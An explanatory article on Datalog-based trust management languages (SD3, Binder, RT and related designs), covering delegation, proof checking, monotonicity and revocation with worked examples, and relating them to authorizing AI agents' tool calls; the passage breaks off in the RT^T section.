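# Datalog-based trust management languages and what they teach about authorizing AI agents

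## Access control between strangers, and the logic language Datalog

Trust management is an approach to computer security in which a service uses signed statements from many parties, without a central list of known users, to decide whether to grant a request. A principal is anyone or anything that can make a statement or a request, such as a person, an organization, a cryptographic key or a running program. A credential is a statement signed by one principal that another can use in its decisions. Between 2001 and 2012, researchers designed languages for writing credentials and policies, including SD3, Binder, the RT family, SecPAL and DKAL. Most of these languages build on Datalog, a small logic language from database research.

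*Delegation Logic* (Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum, 2003) tests earlier systems with the example of a bookstore that wants to give a 15% discount to students of a nearby university. The store has never dealt with the student who asks for the discount, and learning the student's name would not help. It needs a statement from the university that this person studies there, and some reason to trust the university on that subject.

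Whatever the policy, each object needs a guard that examines every request for it and decides whether to grant the request. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) call this guard a reference monitor. An AI agent encounters one, or should, when it makes a tool call, which is a request to run an external function such as sending an email or making a payment. The service behind the tool, the agent and the user may each belong to a different organization, so the service is in the same position as the bookstore.

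### Lists of names

Most guards consult an access control list, whose entries have the form "user Foo can read file Bar". This works inside one operating system, which has already identified the user. *Distributed Trust* (Ioannidis and Keromytis, 2004) gives several reasons why it works badly across organizations. The service must first establish who the requester is. A head office can certify the authorities below it, but the permissions appear only in the local lists at the end of the chain, and those lists drift apart. Conditions that do not fit the list format end up in application code, so changing a policy can mean rewriting a program. Systems also differ in whom they trust. System A may rely on B but not C to identify users, while B does rely on C. Size is also a problem, since ten thousand users and a thousand files make ten million user-and-file pairs, even before anyone adds a condition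 such as the time of day.

Public-key certificates solve part of the problem. The holder of a secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A traditional certificate binds a public key to a name. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) lists seven steps that an application takes with such a certificate: check signatures, check for revocation, find a path to a trusted certifier, extract the name, look it up in a database of permitted actions, judge whether local policy allows the action, and proceed. The database has no entry for a stranger, and certificates don't help judge whether policy allows an action, so programmers write that part again for every application.

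### Proofs instead of names

Blaze and colleagues proposed binding keys directly to the actions they may authorize, and they named the general problem trust management. In their example, a bank's policy requires at least *k* officers to approve a loan of up to $1,000,000. An employee needs a credential to prove that they count as one of the *k*, and the bank must specify who may issue such credentials, which is a trust relationship. Using one language for policies, credentials, and trust relationships reduces the seven steps to four: check the signatures, check for revocation, pass everything to a general-purpose engine, and proceed if the engine approves. Ioannidis and Keromytis describe the engine as checking whether the set *C* of credentials proves that request *r* complies with local policy *P*. They add that its answer is only advisory and an application can ignore it, so a reference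 monitor is still needed to enforce it.

Three early designs shaped later trust management languages. In PolicyMaker, the 1996 prototype, each credential contained a small program, which could, for instance, let a key sign purchase orders up to $500 alone and up to $5,000 with a second signature. With arbitrary programs, the compliance question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The working version guaranteed correct answers only for credentials whose approval could never become a refusal when more evidence was added. KeyNote, PolicyMaker's successor, replaced the programs with a fixed expression language that had no loops. The third design, SPKI/SDSI, merged two projects. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) describes a certificate that binds names or permissions to keys and is mainly for authorization. SDSI contributed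 local names, which let one party refer to a group that another party defines.

KeyNote cannot directly express the bookstore's student discount, because a KeyNote credential must list the keys that receive the permission and cannot grant it to "anyone who is a student". Li and colleagues describe two workarounds. The store could delegate the discount to the university, which would then have to sign a separate delegation for every student and every merchant. Or the university could create a key for each group, such as all students, graduate students or faculty, but the store would need some other system to find out which key stood for which group. SDSI's names can express the simple discount but cannot require that someone be both a student and a member of a professional society. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival language, but their objection to KeyNote follows from its credential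 format.

### "Says", and delegation on a stated subject

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) presents a logic built around the operator *says*. The formula "A says s" means that principal A made statement s, whether or not s is true. "A controls s" is short for "if A says s, then s", so an access control list for s is a list of principals who control s. "A speaks for B" means that whatever A says, B says too.

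Suppose a file server holds the formulas "Alice controls delete(f)" and "key K speaks for Alice", and receives a request to delete f signed with K. The server starts from "K says delete(f)". Because K speaks for Alice, it derives "Alice says delete(f)", and because Alice controls delete(f), it derives delete(f). Unlike an ordinary list lookup, this derivation states a justification for each step.

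Abadi and colleagues showed that validity in their full calculus of principals is undecidable, and that even a fairly general form of the access question takes exponential time. They then restricted the syntax until a simple algorithm could answer it. "Speaks for" is also coarse, because it hands over all of a principal's authority unless the principal first adopts a limited role.

Delegation Logic, which Li and colleagues first presented in 1999 and 2000, brought *says* into logic programming, where programs consist of if-then rules. Delegation means letting another principal's statements count as one's own on a stated subject. Each delegation has a depth that limits how many times the recipient may pass it on. In their main example, ShopA approves an order if the customer has good credit. It delegates credit ratings to BankB with depth 2, so BankB may delegate one step further. BankB has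 signed a rule that a customer has good credit if two of the card companies W, X and Y confirm an account in good standing.

Carl brings statements from X and Y. ShopA derives "BankB says Carl has good credit", then uses the delegation to derive "ShopA says Carl has good credit", and approves. David brings statements from Y and a company Z. Only Y is on BankB's list, so ShopA declines.

A compiler translates such a policy into an ordinary logic program, which can then be run. It labels each statement with its issuer and the number of delegation steps behind it, and a delegation applies only while that number stays within the delegation's depth limit. Because the translation turns delegation into ordinary rules and facts, the properties of the underlying rule language matter a great deal.

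### Datalog from the beginning

That underlying language was Datalog. Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca (1989), in *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog*, describe it as a database query language based on logic programming, and database researchers had studied it intensively through the 1980s. A Datalog program contains facts and rules. A fact is a predicate, meaning the name of a property or relation, applied to constants. DeTreville (2002), in *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language*, writes an entry of an access control list as the fact `can(john_smith, read, resource_r)`. A rule with a variable can replace a whole column of such entries:

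```
can(X, read, resource_r) :- employee(X, bigco).
```

The rule lets any employee of BigCo read the resource. The sign `:-` means "if", and capital letters mark variables. The part before the sign is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body, where a comma means "and".

Suppose Ana manages Ben, Ben manages Chloe and Chloe manages Dev at a company. Dev has submitted a purchase request, r1, and anyone above the submitter may approve it.

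```
manages(ana, ben).
manages(ben, chloe).
manages(chloe, dev).
submitted(dev, r1).

above(X, Y) :- manages(X, Y).
above(X, Z) :- manages(X, Y), above(Y, Z).
may_approve(X, R) :- submitted(Y, R), above(X, Y).
```

The second rule for `above` is recursive because `above` appears in both its head and its body. Recursion lets three short rules cover a chain of any length. Evaluating the program means applying every rule in every possible way to the facts known so far, adding the results, and repeating.

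| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 0 | the four given facts |
| 1 | above(ana, ben), above(ben, chloe), above(chloe, dev) |
| 2 | above(ana, chloe), above(ben, dev), may_approve(chloe, r1) |
| 3 | above(ana, dev), may_approve(ben, r1) |
| 4 | may_approve(ana, r1) |
| 5 | none |

In round 2, for example, `manages(ben, chloe)` and `above(chloe, dev)` together imply `above(ben, dev)`, which in round 3 gives Ben the right to approve. Round 5 adds nothing, so the thirteen facts accumulated by then are a fixed point, meaning that applying the rules again changes nothing.

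It is also the least fixed point, the smallest set that contains the given facts and satisfies all the rules. Using the smallest set matters for security because larger sets can also satisfy the rules. One of these is the set of every fact that these names and predicates could form, in which Dev is allowed to approve Dev's own request. *Modern Datalog* (Krötzsch, 2025) shows that the least set contains exactly the facts that have a proof tree, a derivation leading back to given facts. So nobody gets access without a derivation, which an auditor can inspect afterwards.

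**Termination.** Plain Datalog has no function symbols, so rules can rearrange existing constants but never construct new ones. The example has five constants and two derived predicates, each with two arguments, which allows at most 2 × 5² = 50 derived facts. Every round before the last adds at least one of them, so evaluation stops after at most 51 rounds. This holds even when the data is circular. If someone adds `manages(dev, ana)`, evaluation still stops, but everyone is now above everyone, including themselves, and Dev may approve r1. Termination therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible policy. Krötzsch points out that termination itself is no longer guaranteed once a program can create new values, for instance by adding 1 to a number without limit.

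**Data complexity** is how evaluation time grows with the number of facts while the rules stay fixed. With *d* constants, a rule with three variables can match in at most *d*³ ways, and a two-place predicate has at most *d*² facts. These exponents are fixed because the rules are, so evaluation takes polynomial time, and doubling *d* multiplies the work by at most a constant factor. When the rules can grow too, Krötzsch gives exponential time as the worst case, because the exponents grow with the number of variables or arguments.

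Assuming that the rules are fixed is reasonable for a company database but less obviously so in trust management, where a credential such as BankB's is itself a rule from outside the service. A service can restore the polynomial bound by rejecting rules with more than a set number of variables.

**Safe rules.** In a safe rule, every variable in the head also occurs in the body. Consider an unsafe one:

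```
may_approve(X, R) :- director(X).
```

The rule is meant to let directors approve anything, but nothing in the body restricts R. If R ranges over all possible constants, the rule produces infinitely many facts. If R ranges only over the constants in the program, adding an unrelated credential that mentions a new name changes the output. Adding `submitted(Y, R)` to the body repairs the rule, since R must now be a request someone has submitted. This check on a rule's syntax is the simplest safety condition, and a program can perform it before evaluating anything.

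Plain Datalog programs are monotonic, meaning that new facts can add permissions but never remove them. This is because a rule's body can require that a fact be present but not that one be absent, so any match that exists today still exists after more facts arrive. DeTreville considers this the right property for a distributed system because a requester can never gain by withholding a statement. A proof that a client assembles from a few credentials also remains valid at a service that holds many more.

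Adding `not suspended(X)` to the approval rule removes this protection, because if Ben were suspended, he would benefit by keeping the suspension notice from the service. (Database researchers do have a disciplined form of "not", called stratified negation.) However, monotonicity excludes policies that consult a list of revoked credentials, as Ioannidis and Keromytis note, although a service can demand a fresh certificate of non-revocation instead. Li and colleagues found a subtler gap. One person who is both an accountant and a manager can satisfy a policy that requires a signature from each, and the monotonic version of Delegation Logic cannot require two different people.

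Monotonicity also doesn't protect against false additions. If Dev can insert the fact `manages(dev, dev)`, Dev can approve r1 two rounds later. Plain Datalog treats every fact in its database as true. This is tolerable when one administrator maintains the database, but useless when the facts come from strangers, unless each fact includes the name of the principal who said it.

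## SD3 and Binder: signed facts and rules, 2001 to 2002

Two languages attached that name with digital signatures. Their designers presented them at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, SD3 in 2001 and Binder in 2002. *SD3* (Jim, 2001) combines a Datalog-based policy language with an evaluator and a system for retrieving certificates, which is what both designers call credentials. The name stands for Secure Dynamically Distributed Datalog, according to Purdue University's lecture slides, *Overview of Trust Management*. An SD3 certificate can hold only facts, while a Binder certificate can also hold rules, and most of the differences between the two designs follow from that.

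### Fetching what is missing

If a requester left out a credential, earlier trust management engines denied the request, even if the credential was publicly available on a server. Gunter and Jim (1998), in *Policy-Directed Certificate Retrieval*, had already addressed this problem with QCM, a system in which the policy itself directed the search for certificates, with no extra work for the requester or the policy writer. According to Zurko's summary in *The 2001 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* (2001), an SD3 engine that cannot answer a query from the certificates it holds sends a query to another engine, which may in turn contact others.

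Retrieval suits SD3's top-down evaluation, which Abadi and Loo, in *Towards a Declarative Language and System for Secure Networking*, note is also how a practical implementation of Binder works. A top-down engine starts from the request, looks for rules whose head matches it, and turns their bodies into further questions. It can send any question it can't answer locally to another party. The purchase-order example above worked bottom-up, from facts to conclusions, and derived nine new facts, although whether Ben may approve r1 depends on only three of them.

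A top-down engine can run forever if it does not record the queries it has already tried. Suppose the database contains the fact `manages(dev, ana)`, which makes the management chain circular, and someone asks whether Ana is above an outsider, Zoe. The engine then checks the same for Ben, then Chloe, then Dev, and then Ana again. This loop can continue forever even though Datalog guarantees that the set of derivable facts is finite.

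Jim's application was a secure version of the Domain Name System (DNS), which maps the names of internet hosts to their numerical addresses. DNS already relies on delegation. The root server assigns parts of the name space to other servers, which can assign parts of their own. To find a host in a university's physics department, a local server asks the root, which refers it to a server further down, and so on until it reaches one that has the address. In the original protocol, a forged reply at any step can send the user to the wrong machine.

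SD3 defines the whole lookup as one relation between a name and an address, and Zurko lists five cases the definition must cover. The resolver, the program that looks up names, uses a local address record if there is one. Otherwise it uses the key and address it has found for one server to ask that server securely about the next step down. It accepts an address record only if the right party signed it. It searches recursively down the tree, and if the name is not below the current server, it goes to the root. The records include each server's key as well as its address, so the resolver accepts a reply about the physics host only if the signature verifies under the key that the level above gave for the physics department.

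An attendee asked what BIND, the standard DNS server software, does that these five cases do not. Jim replied that the short program was roughly what BIND should be doing, but that BIND also handles revocation, updates and a different message format. Zurko records that the SD3 version lacked the revocation it would need to scale. Someone else asked whether the overhead would grow disproportionately in a full-sized system. Jim believed it would not, but his only evidence was a prototype running a simulation, so the case for SD3 depended much more on its design than on measurements.

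### A proof with every answer

An engine that sends queries across a network is more complicated than one that only reads its input, and Jim expected people to worry that it was too complicated to trust. Zurko lists its parts as a signature check, an optimizer, a cache and a core evaluator. In an ordinary design, all four belong to the trusted computing base, the code whose errors can break the system's security. A five-case policy is easy to review, but reviewing it does little good if a bug in the cache can change the answer.

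SD3's evaluator therefore produces a proof with every answer. A small checker goes through the proof before the engine returns the answer, and reports an error if any step fails. For the purchase order, a proof that Ben may approve r1 could look like this:

```
1  manages(chloe, dev)     given
2  above(chloe, dev)       from 1, by the first rule for above
3  manages(ben, chloe)     given
4  above(ben, dev)         from 3 and 2, by the second rule for above
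5  submitted(dev, r1)      given
6  may_approve(ben, r1)    from 5 and 4, by the rule for may_approve
```

An engine finds these lines by searching the facts and rules, and a fast engine shortens the search with caching and optimization. The checker doesn't need to search, because it only confirms that each line is a given fact or follows from earlier lines by the named rule once constants replace the variables. Each step in SD3's real proofs is just as simple, though the proofs are long and very detailed.

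The checker rejects any wrong answer, because no correct proof of it exists. It also rejects a right answer with a wrong proof, which exposes a bug in the evaluator. Bugs in the optimizer, the cache, the core evaluator or the retrieval code therefore cannot wrongly grant anyone access. The remaining trusted computing base is comparable in size to SPKI's, according to Zurko's account of the talk.

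The checker must still be correct, and so must the code that verifies signatures, because a proof assumes that a certain key signed a certain fact. The policy and the data must also be right, because the checker would accept a valid proof that starts from a false fact. The guarantee doesn't cover refusals. If a bug makes the evaluator miss a proof, the checker has nothing to examine, and someone with a valid right is denied access. That is the safer kind of error for access control, but in a name service it means that users can't reach a host.

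*Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean* (Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about Datalog engines in general. It points out that engines built for billions of facts are highly optimized and contain bugs. Verifying a whole engine is hard, and the languages that allow it may produce slower programs. Some engines can already record their inferences, so the researchers check that record instead. They go further than SD3 by writing the checker in Lean, a language in which a programmer can prove a program correct, so users don't have to trust the checker just because it is short.

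### From signed answers to signed rules

In *Making certificates programmable*, a companion to the paper on Binder, DeTreville (2002) argues for putting rules into certificates. The argument starts from a world without certificates, where a central service answers every access question. This service would be slow and often unavailable, and nobody could administer it, because it would contain the rules of thousands or millions of independent organizations. Other services could at least store the answers they received. A certificate in its simplest form is such a stored answer, signed by the central service. The signature lets a service accept the certificate from anyone, including the client, who can collect it long before needing it.

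A certificate that stores an answer from the central service normally covers a single question. To make certificates more useful, DeTreville treats the central service as a database with tables, such as a list of employees, and views, which are tables computed from other tables, such as the list of full-time employees. A certificate can then contain a few rows of a table or the definition of a view, and a service that holds both kinds can work out answers that the central service never gave.

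The last step is to split the database among services. The human resources department keeps the employee table, another service defines who counts as full-time, and the service that controls a resource defines who may use it. Each definition identifies the public keys of the services whose tables and views it uses. In this design, one service trusts another if its views depend on the other's tables or views.

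Binder expresses this arrangement in Datalog. Each party has a context, which is a local program with its own pair of cryptographic keys, and the public key serves as the context's name. To export a statement, the context signs it with its private key. The statement may be a fact, a rule or something the context has derived. Another context that imports the certificate checks the signature and puts the signer's key and the word *says* in front of the statement. If `bigco_hr` stands for the public key of the HR department at BigCo, an imported fact looks like this:

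```
bigco_hr says employee(john_smith, bigco).
```

By itself this line has no effect. Service S lets someone read resource R only if it can derive a fact such as `can(john_smith, read, resource_r)`, and its rule for doing so requires `employee(X, bigco)` with no *says* in front. S has to add a rule that connects the two:

```
employee(X, bigco) :- bigco_hr says employee(X, bigco).
```

In Binder, S trusts BigCo HR by having this rule. The rule is much narrower than "speaks for" because it covers only one predicate about one company. If BigCo HR also signed `can(john_smith, write, resource_r)`, S would store that statement without acting on it. S would not act on `employee(mallory, bigco)` signed by a stranger either, because it has no rule about that stranger's statements.

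The protection depends on how carefully S's rules are written. Binder allows a variable in the speaker's position, which is useful when S keeps a table of the keys it recognizes. If a rule includes `Y says employee(X, bigco)` but doesn't look up Y in that table, S will accept such a statement from anyone who signs it. The safety check on the rule's syntax would not catch this mistake.

### One employee, two routes

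In DeTreville's main example, BigCo has a unit called BigCo Labs (BCL) with its own HR department. BigCo HR trusts BCL HR to say who works at BCL, and all BCL employees count as BigCo employees. John Smith works at BCL and wants to read resource R at service S, which deals only with BigCo HR.

On one route, BigCo HR draws the conclusion and S receives the result. BCL HR exports the fact that John Smith works there as certificate c1. BigCo HR imports it into a context with two rules:

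```
% in the context of BigCo HR
bcl_hr says employee(john_smith, bcl).                  % imported from c1
employee(X, bcl)   :- bcl_hr says employee(X, bcl).
employee(X, bigco) :- employee(X, bcl).
```

BigCo HR derives `employee(john_smith, bcl)` and then `employee(john_smith, bigco)`, and exports the second fact as certificate c2. S imports c2, applies its own rule about BigCo HR, and grants access without any information about BCL.

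On the other route, BigCo HR exports its two rules, as certificates c3 and c4, and S draws the conclusion itself. Rules need more care on import than facts do. Their heads receive the signer's name, just as facts do, and so does every atom in the body that has no speaker yet. (An atom is a predicate with its arguments.) Atoms in the body that already have a speaker keep it. S then holds the following:

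```
% in the context of service S
bcl_hr says employee(john_smith, bcl).                                % c1
bigco_hr says employee(X, bcl)   :- bcl_hr says employee(X, bcl).     % c3
bigco_hr says employee(X, bigco) :- bigco_hr says employee(X, bcl).   % c4
employee(X, bigco)       :- bigco_hr says employee(X, bigco).         % local
can(X, read, resource_r) :- employee(X, bigco).                       % local
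```

From c1 and c3, S derives that BigCo HR says John Smith is a BCL employee. With c4, it derives that BigCo HR says he is a BigCo employee. S then applies the two local rules to complete the derivation.

The import procedure also stops outsiders from supplying the connecting rule that S left out. Suppose a stranger signs a rule that everyone who works anywhere may read resource R. On import, the rule's head becomes "the stranger says X can read R", so the rule can only produce more statements by the stranger. S acts on statements without a speaker, and those can come only from S's own program.

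On the route through c2, BigCo HR has to issue a certificate for every BCL employee, and it can stop as soon as it loses confidence in BCL HR. With c3 and c4, BigCo HR signs two rules once and can then go offline, and each new employee needs only a certificate from BCL HR. But the rules reveal to S how BigCo organizes its personnel decisions, and if BigCo HR changes its mind, someone has to revoke c3.

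### The translation into Datalog, and why quotation stops at one level

A Binder program becomes plain Datalog when the speaker moves into an extra argument of each predicate. Local statements get the constant `null` in that position, a constant that appears nowhere else. The program at S turns into this:

```
employee(bcl_hr, john_smith, bcl).
employee(bigco_hr, X, bcl)     :- employee(bcl_hr, X, bcl).
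employee(bigco_hr, X, bigco)   :- employee(bigco_hr, X, bcl).
employee(null, X, bigco)       :- employee(bigco_hr, X, bigco).
can(null, X, read, resource_r) :- employee(null, X, bigco).
```

Bottom-up evaluation adds one fact in each of four rounds, ending with `can(null, john_smith, read, resource_r)`. After the translation, evaluating *says* requires no special logic, so Binder keeps Datalog's least fixed point and polynomial-time evaluation.

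The translation works because Binder allows only one level of quotation. A context can import a fact or derived atom only if it has no speaker attached, and a rule only if its head has none. S therefore cannot import a certificate in which BigCo HR attests to what BCL HR said, and needs BCL HR's original certificate instead. For the same reason, S cannot pass on an imported statement under its own signature.

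The limit also explains the odd form of c3. In the context of BigCo HR, the rule applies to statements BigCo HR has received from BCL HR. A literal import would have two levels, "BigCo HR says that BCL HR says". Binder drops the outer one, so at S the rule applies to whatever S has received from BCL HR, even if BigCo HR never received it. This does no harm here, since BigCo HR presumably means to trust BCL HR's statements wherever they turn up.

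DeTreville says the limit keeps Binder decidable. A more general Binder could let any number of speakers precede an atom, and could also attach speakers to the constants inside it, so that each party had its own name space. DeTreville expected such a language to become undecidable quickly. Suppose one rule states that whenever A says something, B says that A said it, and another rule states the reverse. One statement by A then produces a report by B, a report by A of that report, and so on, each longer than the last. Nested quotation would build ever-larger terms, as the function symbols that Datalog leaves out can, and evaluation might never reach a fixed point.

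DeTreville suspected that the restriction would matter little in practice and that some milder extension could stay within polynomial time. (DKAL later took up nested quotation.) In 2002 there was little evidence for either point. Most of the experience with Binder came from small programs that DeTreville ran in an existing Prolog system, many of them translated from other security languages. DeTreville also wondered whether the language was already too easy to misuse.

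The translations did show policies that older formats handled badly. One example grants access to anyone whom one Democratic and one Republican senator have vouched for. SDSI/SPKI can require some number of approvals from a single group, but can't easily require one from each of two groups. Binder needs only one rule, with a variable for each senator. The rule doesn't have to state that the senators are different people, because no senator belongs to both parties.

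### What a certificate with rules adds, and what it costs

SD3 cannot use certificates c3 and c4, because both contain rules, but it can reach the same result through queries. The engine at S queries an engine at BigCo HR, which applies its own rules, queries BCL HR if necessary, and returns a signed fact. This works well for DNS, where servers are already online. Binder's signed rules are better suited to parties that are rarely reachable, or that would rather publish a policy once than answer a query for every visitor.

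Unlike Delegation Logic, SD3 and Binder do not limit how far a trusted party may delegate. In Binder, BigCo HR could export a rule that lets any contractor decide who counts as an employee, and S would accept the results. Importing only facts would not help S much, because BigCo HR could apply the rule privately and sign the conclusions. If S has c3, it can at least detect the delegation and reject it.

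Rules from outside also weaken DeTreville's guarantee of polynomial time, which covers only the program a context holds at a given moment. A client could overload the service by submitting a rule with very many variables. A certificate that lists only facts cannot do this, so SD3's restriction gives some protection. Top-down evaluation reduces the risk for Binder, because the engine evaluates a stranger's rule only if a query leads to it. A signer whose statements S accepts could still cause the same problem, deliberately or by writing a rule badly.

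Abadi and Loo found a different gap in Binder, which is that a principal cannot keep its conclusions secret from chosen others. Suppose Alice's context derives that P may access a file, and Alice wants to tell only P. Binder cannot express that restriction, so any principal can import the statement. Their own language, SeNDlog, adds a recipient to the head of a rule, both to keep conclusions private and to avoid broadcasting them.

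### Proofs from the client

In SD3, the proof passes between two parts of the same engine. DeTreville proposed that the client could build the proof instead. John Smith's computer would collect c1, c3 and c4, obtain the two local rules from S, work out the four derivation steps, and send the proof with the request. S would then check three signatures and four rule applications. S can send its rules in advance because certificates can carry Binder statements, including policies.

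This moves the search from a busy server to its less busy clients. It also helps against denial-of-service attacks, since a flood of requests no longer forces the server to run a search for each one. However, the server has to reveal its policy to people it may refuse, which some organizations would not accept.

Client-supplied proofs also make stronger logics usable. Appel and Felten had designed a security language based on higher-order logic. It is more powerful than Binder but has no decision procedure, meaning no algorithm that settles every request. A server that only checks proofs doesn't need one. DeTreville objected that this shifts the difficulty to the clients, each of which would need a good deal of custom code to construct its proofs. With Datalog, the same general-purpose search works for every policy.

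Sometimes the client is also the only party able to choose among proofs. In DeTreville's example from digital rights management, a customer might be entitled to play a film through either of two accounts. Each account supports a valid proof, but the server cannot know which one the customer would prefer to use.

### Monotonicity and revocation

Neither Binder nor the database version in *Making certificates programmable* has negation. DeTreville gives two reasons. Negation would give an advantage to a requester who withholds statements, and certificates carry only partial information, so they can show that an authorization exists but never that it doesn't. If S holds no certificate suspending John Smith, he may be in good standing, or the certificate may not have arrived. A rule with "not" would treat both cases alike.

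Stephen Weeks of InterTrust had also argued for monotonic certificates, in the talk just before Jim's in 2001. Zurko reports that an attendee objected, citing the Chinese Wall policy from investment banking, under which someone who has seen one client's data loses access to a competitor's. The objection is sound, and also applies to Binder, because monotonic certificates cannot express a policy that takes rights away as events unfold.

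Revocation runs into the same difficulty. DeTreville concluded that it requires machinery outside the core language, and described three ways to add it.

Each statement has a validity interval, and a conclusion holds only while everything it depends on is valid. If c1 expires on March 31 while c3 and c4 run to the end of the year, John Smith's access ends on March 31. Every context then deletes the expired statement and any conclusion it can no longer derive. An issuer withdraws a right by not renewing the statement that grants it, so a dismissed employee keeps the right until that statement expires. Shorter intervals reduce this exposure but require more frequent signing.

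With freshness constraints, the service that relies on a statement decides how recent it must be. A rule can require `fresh employee(X, bigco)`, and the context must then derive the fact anew for each use, which may mean contacting the signers of old certificates for newer ones. A more general version sets a separate limit for each use, so the service could accept a week-old certificate for reading a file but require a new one for deleting it. The drawback is that access now depends on whether the service can reach the issuer at that moment.

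Binder could handle revocation through references to distributed state. A statement could come with a value, "valid", that starts out true and becomes false if the statement is revoked. Binder rules would check this value directly, perhaps with a limit on how old the reading may be. DeTreville called support for state problematic, but thought Binder might need it anyway to match rights-management languages, which have to count how many times a customer has played a film.

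All three make the validity of a proof depend on time, so a proof that was correct when the client built it may fail when the service checks it a minute later. The service can then tell the client which statement is too old, and the client fetches a newer certificate and rebuilds the proof.

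## The RT family: delegation through roles, 2002 to 2005

A Binder certificate can contain any safe Datalog rule. *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2002), from the same symposium, presents RT, which instead limits credentials to a few fixed forms. Each form translates into a safe Datalog rule without negation. RT is a family of languages. Its core, RT0, has four forms, and RT1, RT2, RT^T and RT^D add features to them.

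### Why a few forms

Li and colleagues wanted a language in which one party can state that another has some attribute, such as being a student. A party should also be able to delegate the authority to make such statements, even to parties it knows only by their attributes, such as "any accredited university". It should be able to infer one attribute from another and attach values such as an age or a credit limit to attributes.

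Delegation Logic could already express all of this, but Li and colleagues found it inconvenient because its basic certificate has only an issuer and a statement. The person the statement describes is just one of its arguments. SD3 has the same drawback. An RT credential always identifies its subject, which makes delegation by attribute shorter to write and lets software work out where to look for credentials.

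Suppose an accrediting board keeps all accreditations, each university keeps its own student records, and a service wants to know whether Alice studies at any accredited university. The service may have to ask the universities one by one. *RT* (Li and Mitchell, 2003) describes a scheme in which each role name has a storage type, which determines whether the issuer or the subject keeps the credential. If Alice keeps her student credential and her university keeps its own accreditation, the service can start with Alice, go to her university and find the accreditation there, without contacting any other university.

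### The four forms

A role in RT is a set of principals, written as its owner followed by a role name. For example, `EPub.student` is the set of principals that EPub counts as students. Only EPub can issue credentials that define this role, and the role contains every principal that any of them admits. RT also treats permissions as roles, so a principal with permission to read a file is a member of the set of principals who may read it.

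The Datalog translation needs only one predicate, where `m(a, r, d)` means that D is a member of A's role r. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, present it as follows, apart from small differences in notation:

| Form | Credential | Datalog | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | `A.r <- D` | `m(a, r, d).` | D belongs to A.r |
| Inclusion | `A.r <- B.r1` | `m(a, r, Z) :- m(b, r1, Z).` | everyone in B.r1 belongs to A.r |
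| Linked role | `A.r <- A.r1.r2` | `m(a, r, Z) :- m(a, r1, Y), m(Y, r2, Z).` | for every Y in A.r1, everyone in Y.r2 belongs to A.r |
| Intersection | `A.r <- B.r1 ∩ C.r2` | `m(a, r, Z) :- m(b, r1, Z), m(c, r2, Z).` | everyone in both B.r1 and C.r2 belongs to A.r |

Inclusion is a form of delegation, because B can change who belongs to A.r by changing B.r1. With a linked role, A delegates to every member of A.r1, including members A doesn't know about. Binder can express this with a variable speaker, but a policy author can forget to check who the speaker is. In RT that check is the first condition of the rule, so the author can't leave it out, although A may still define A.r1 too broadly.

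### Alice's discount

EPub, a fictitious web publisher, offers a discount to anyone who is both a preferred customer and a student. Its parent organization, EOrg, decides who is a preferred customer, and it accepts members of the engineering association IEEE. EPub recognizes any university that the Accrediting Board for Universities (ABU) has accredited. Li and colleagues write the policy and Alice's credentials in eight lines:

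```
1  EPub.disct      <- EPub.preferred ∩ EPub.student
2  EPub.preferred  <- EOrg.preferred
3  EOrg.preferred  <- IEEE.member
4  EPub.student    <- EPub.university.stuID
5  EPub.university <- ABU.accredited
6  ABU.accredited  <- StateU
7  StateU.stuID    <- Alice
8  IEEE.member     <- Alice
```

EPub can then derive the discount in five steps:

```
9   StateU is in EPub.university    from 6, by 5
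10  Alice is in EPub.student        from 9 and 7, by 4
11  Alice is in EOrg.preferred      from 8, by 3
12  Alice is in EPub.preferred      from 11, by 2
13  Alice is in EPub.disct          from 12 and 10, by 1
```

Step 10 applies the linked role's Datalog rule, `m(epub, student, Z) :- m(epub, university, Y), m(Y, stuID, Z)`, with StateU as Y and Alice as Z.

EPub issued lines 1, 2, 4 and 5, and none of them mentions StateU or Alice. StateU signs one student credential that Alice can use with any merchant, which avoids KeyNote's workarounds. If ABU accredits another university, its students qualify immediately. But if ABU accredits a fraudulent one, that university can certify anyone as a student, and they will qualify under EPub's policy.

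### Shared vocabularies

Line 4 works only if all universities mean the same thing by `stuID`. If one of them also gave a `stuID` to visitors who use its library, EPub would treat those visitors as students.

RT addresses this with application domain specification documents. Each document declares role names and the types of their parameters, and should explain in ordinary language when an issuer may grant each role. A credential refers to the document that declares its role names, so two documents can both declare `stuID` without confusion. *RTML*, by Li, Mitchell and colleagues, presents an XML format for RT and compares these documents to C header files. It warns that credentials with incompatible vocabularies may fail to grant an intended permission, or may interact by accident and grant an unintended one.

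Defining a vocabulary is separate from having the authority to use it. ABU can write the document that declares `stuID`, but StateU decides who belongs to `StateU.stuID`. Software can check that a credential has the right parameter types, but not whether StateU followed the written explanation.

### RT1 and RT2: parameters and groups of objects

Role names in RT0 are fixed strings, so a company would need a separate role for the manager of each employee. RT1 adds parameters. In one example, company Alpha gives employees a pay raise if someone authorized to evaluate them reports good performance:

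```
Alpha.evaluatorOf(?Y) <- Alpha.managerOf(?Y)
Alpha.payRaise        <- Alpha.evaluatorOf(this).goodPerformance
```

The question mark indicates a variable, and `this` refers to the employee who would get the raise. The second line translates to `m(alpha, payRaise, Z) :- m(alpha, evaluatorOf, Z, X), m(X, goodPerformance, Z)`, where the parameter is an extra argument before the member. This rule requires X to be an evaluator of Z, so praise from someone else's manager doesn't count.

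RT2 adds sets of objects, such as files, which principals define in the same way as roles. Alpha can then write a single credential that lets each project's team read that project's documents, without naming any team member or file. If file A is among the documents of project 1 and Bob is on the project 1 team, Bob may read file A.

### RT^T: two different people, without "not"

An intersection can require one person to hold two roles, but it cannot require two people. Delegation Logic had this problem with the accountant who was also a manager and could provide both signatures. Within a single organization, administrators often solve it by making the roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold both. To enforce that, a system has to know that a person does not hold the other role, which certificates cannot show. (A later version of RT did add a form of negation.)

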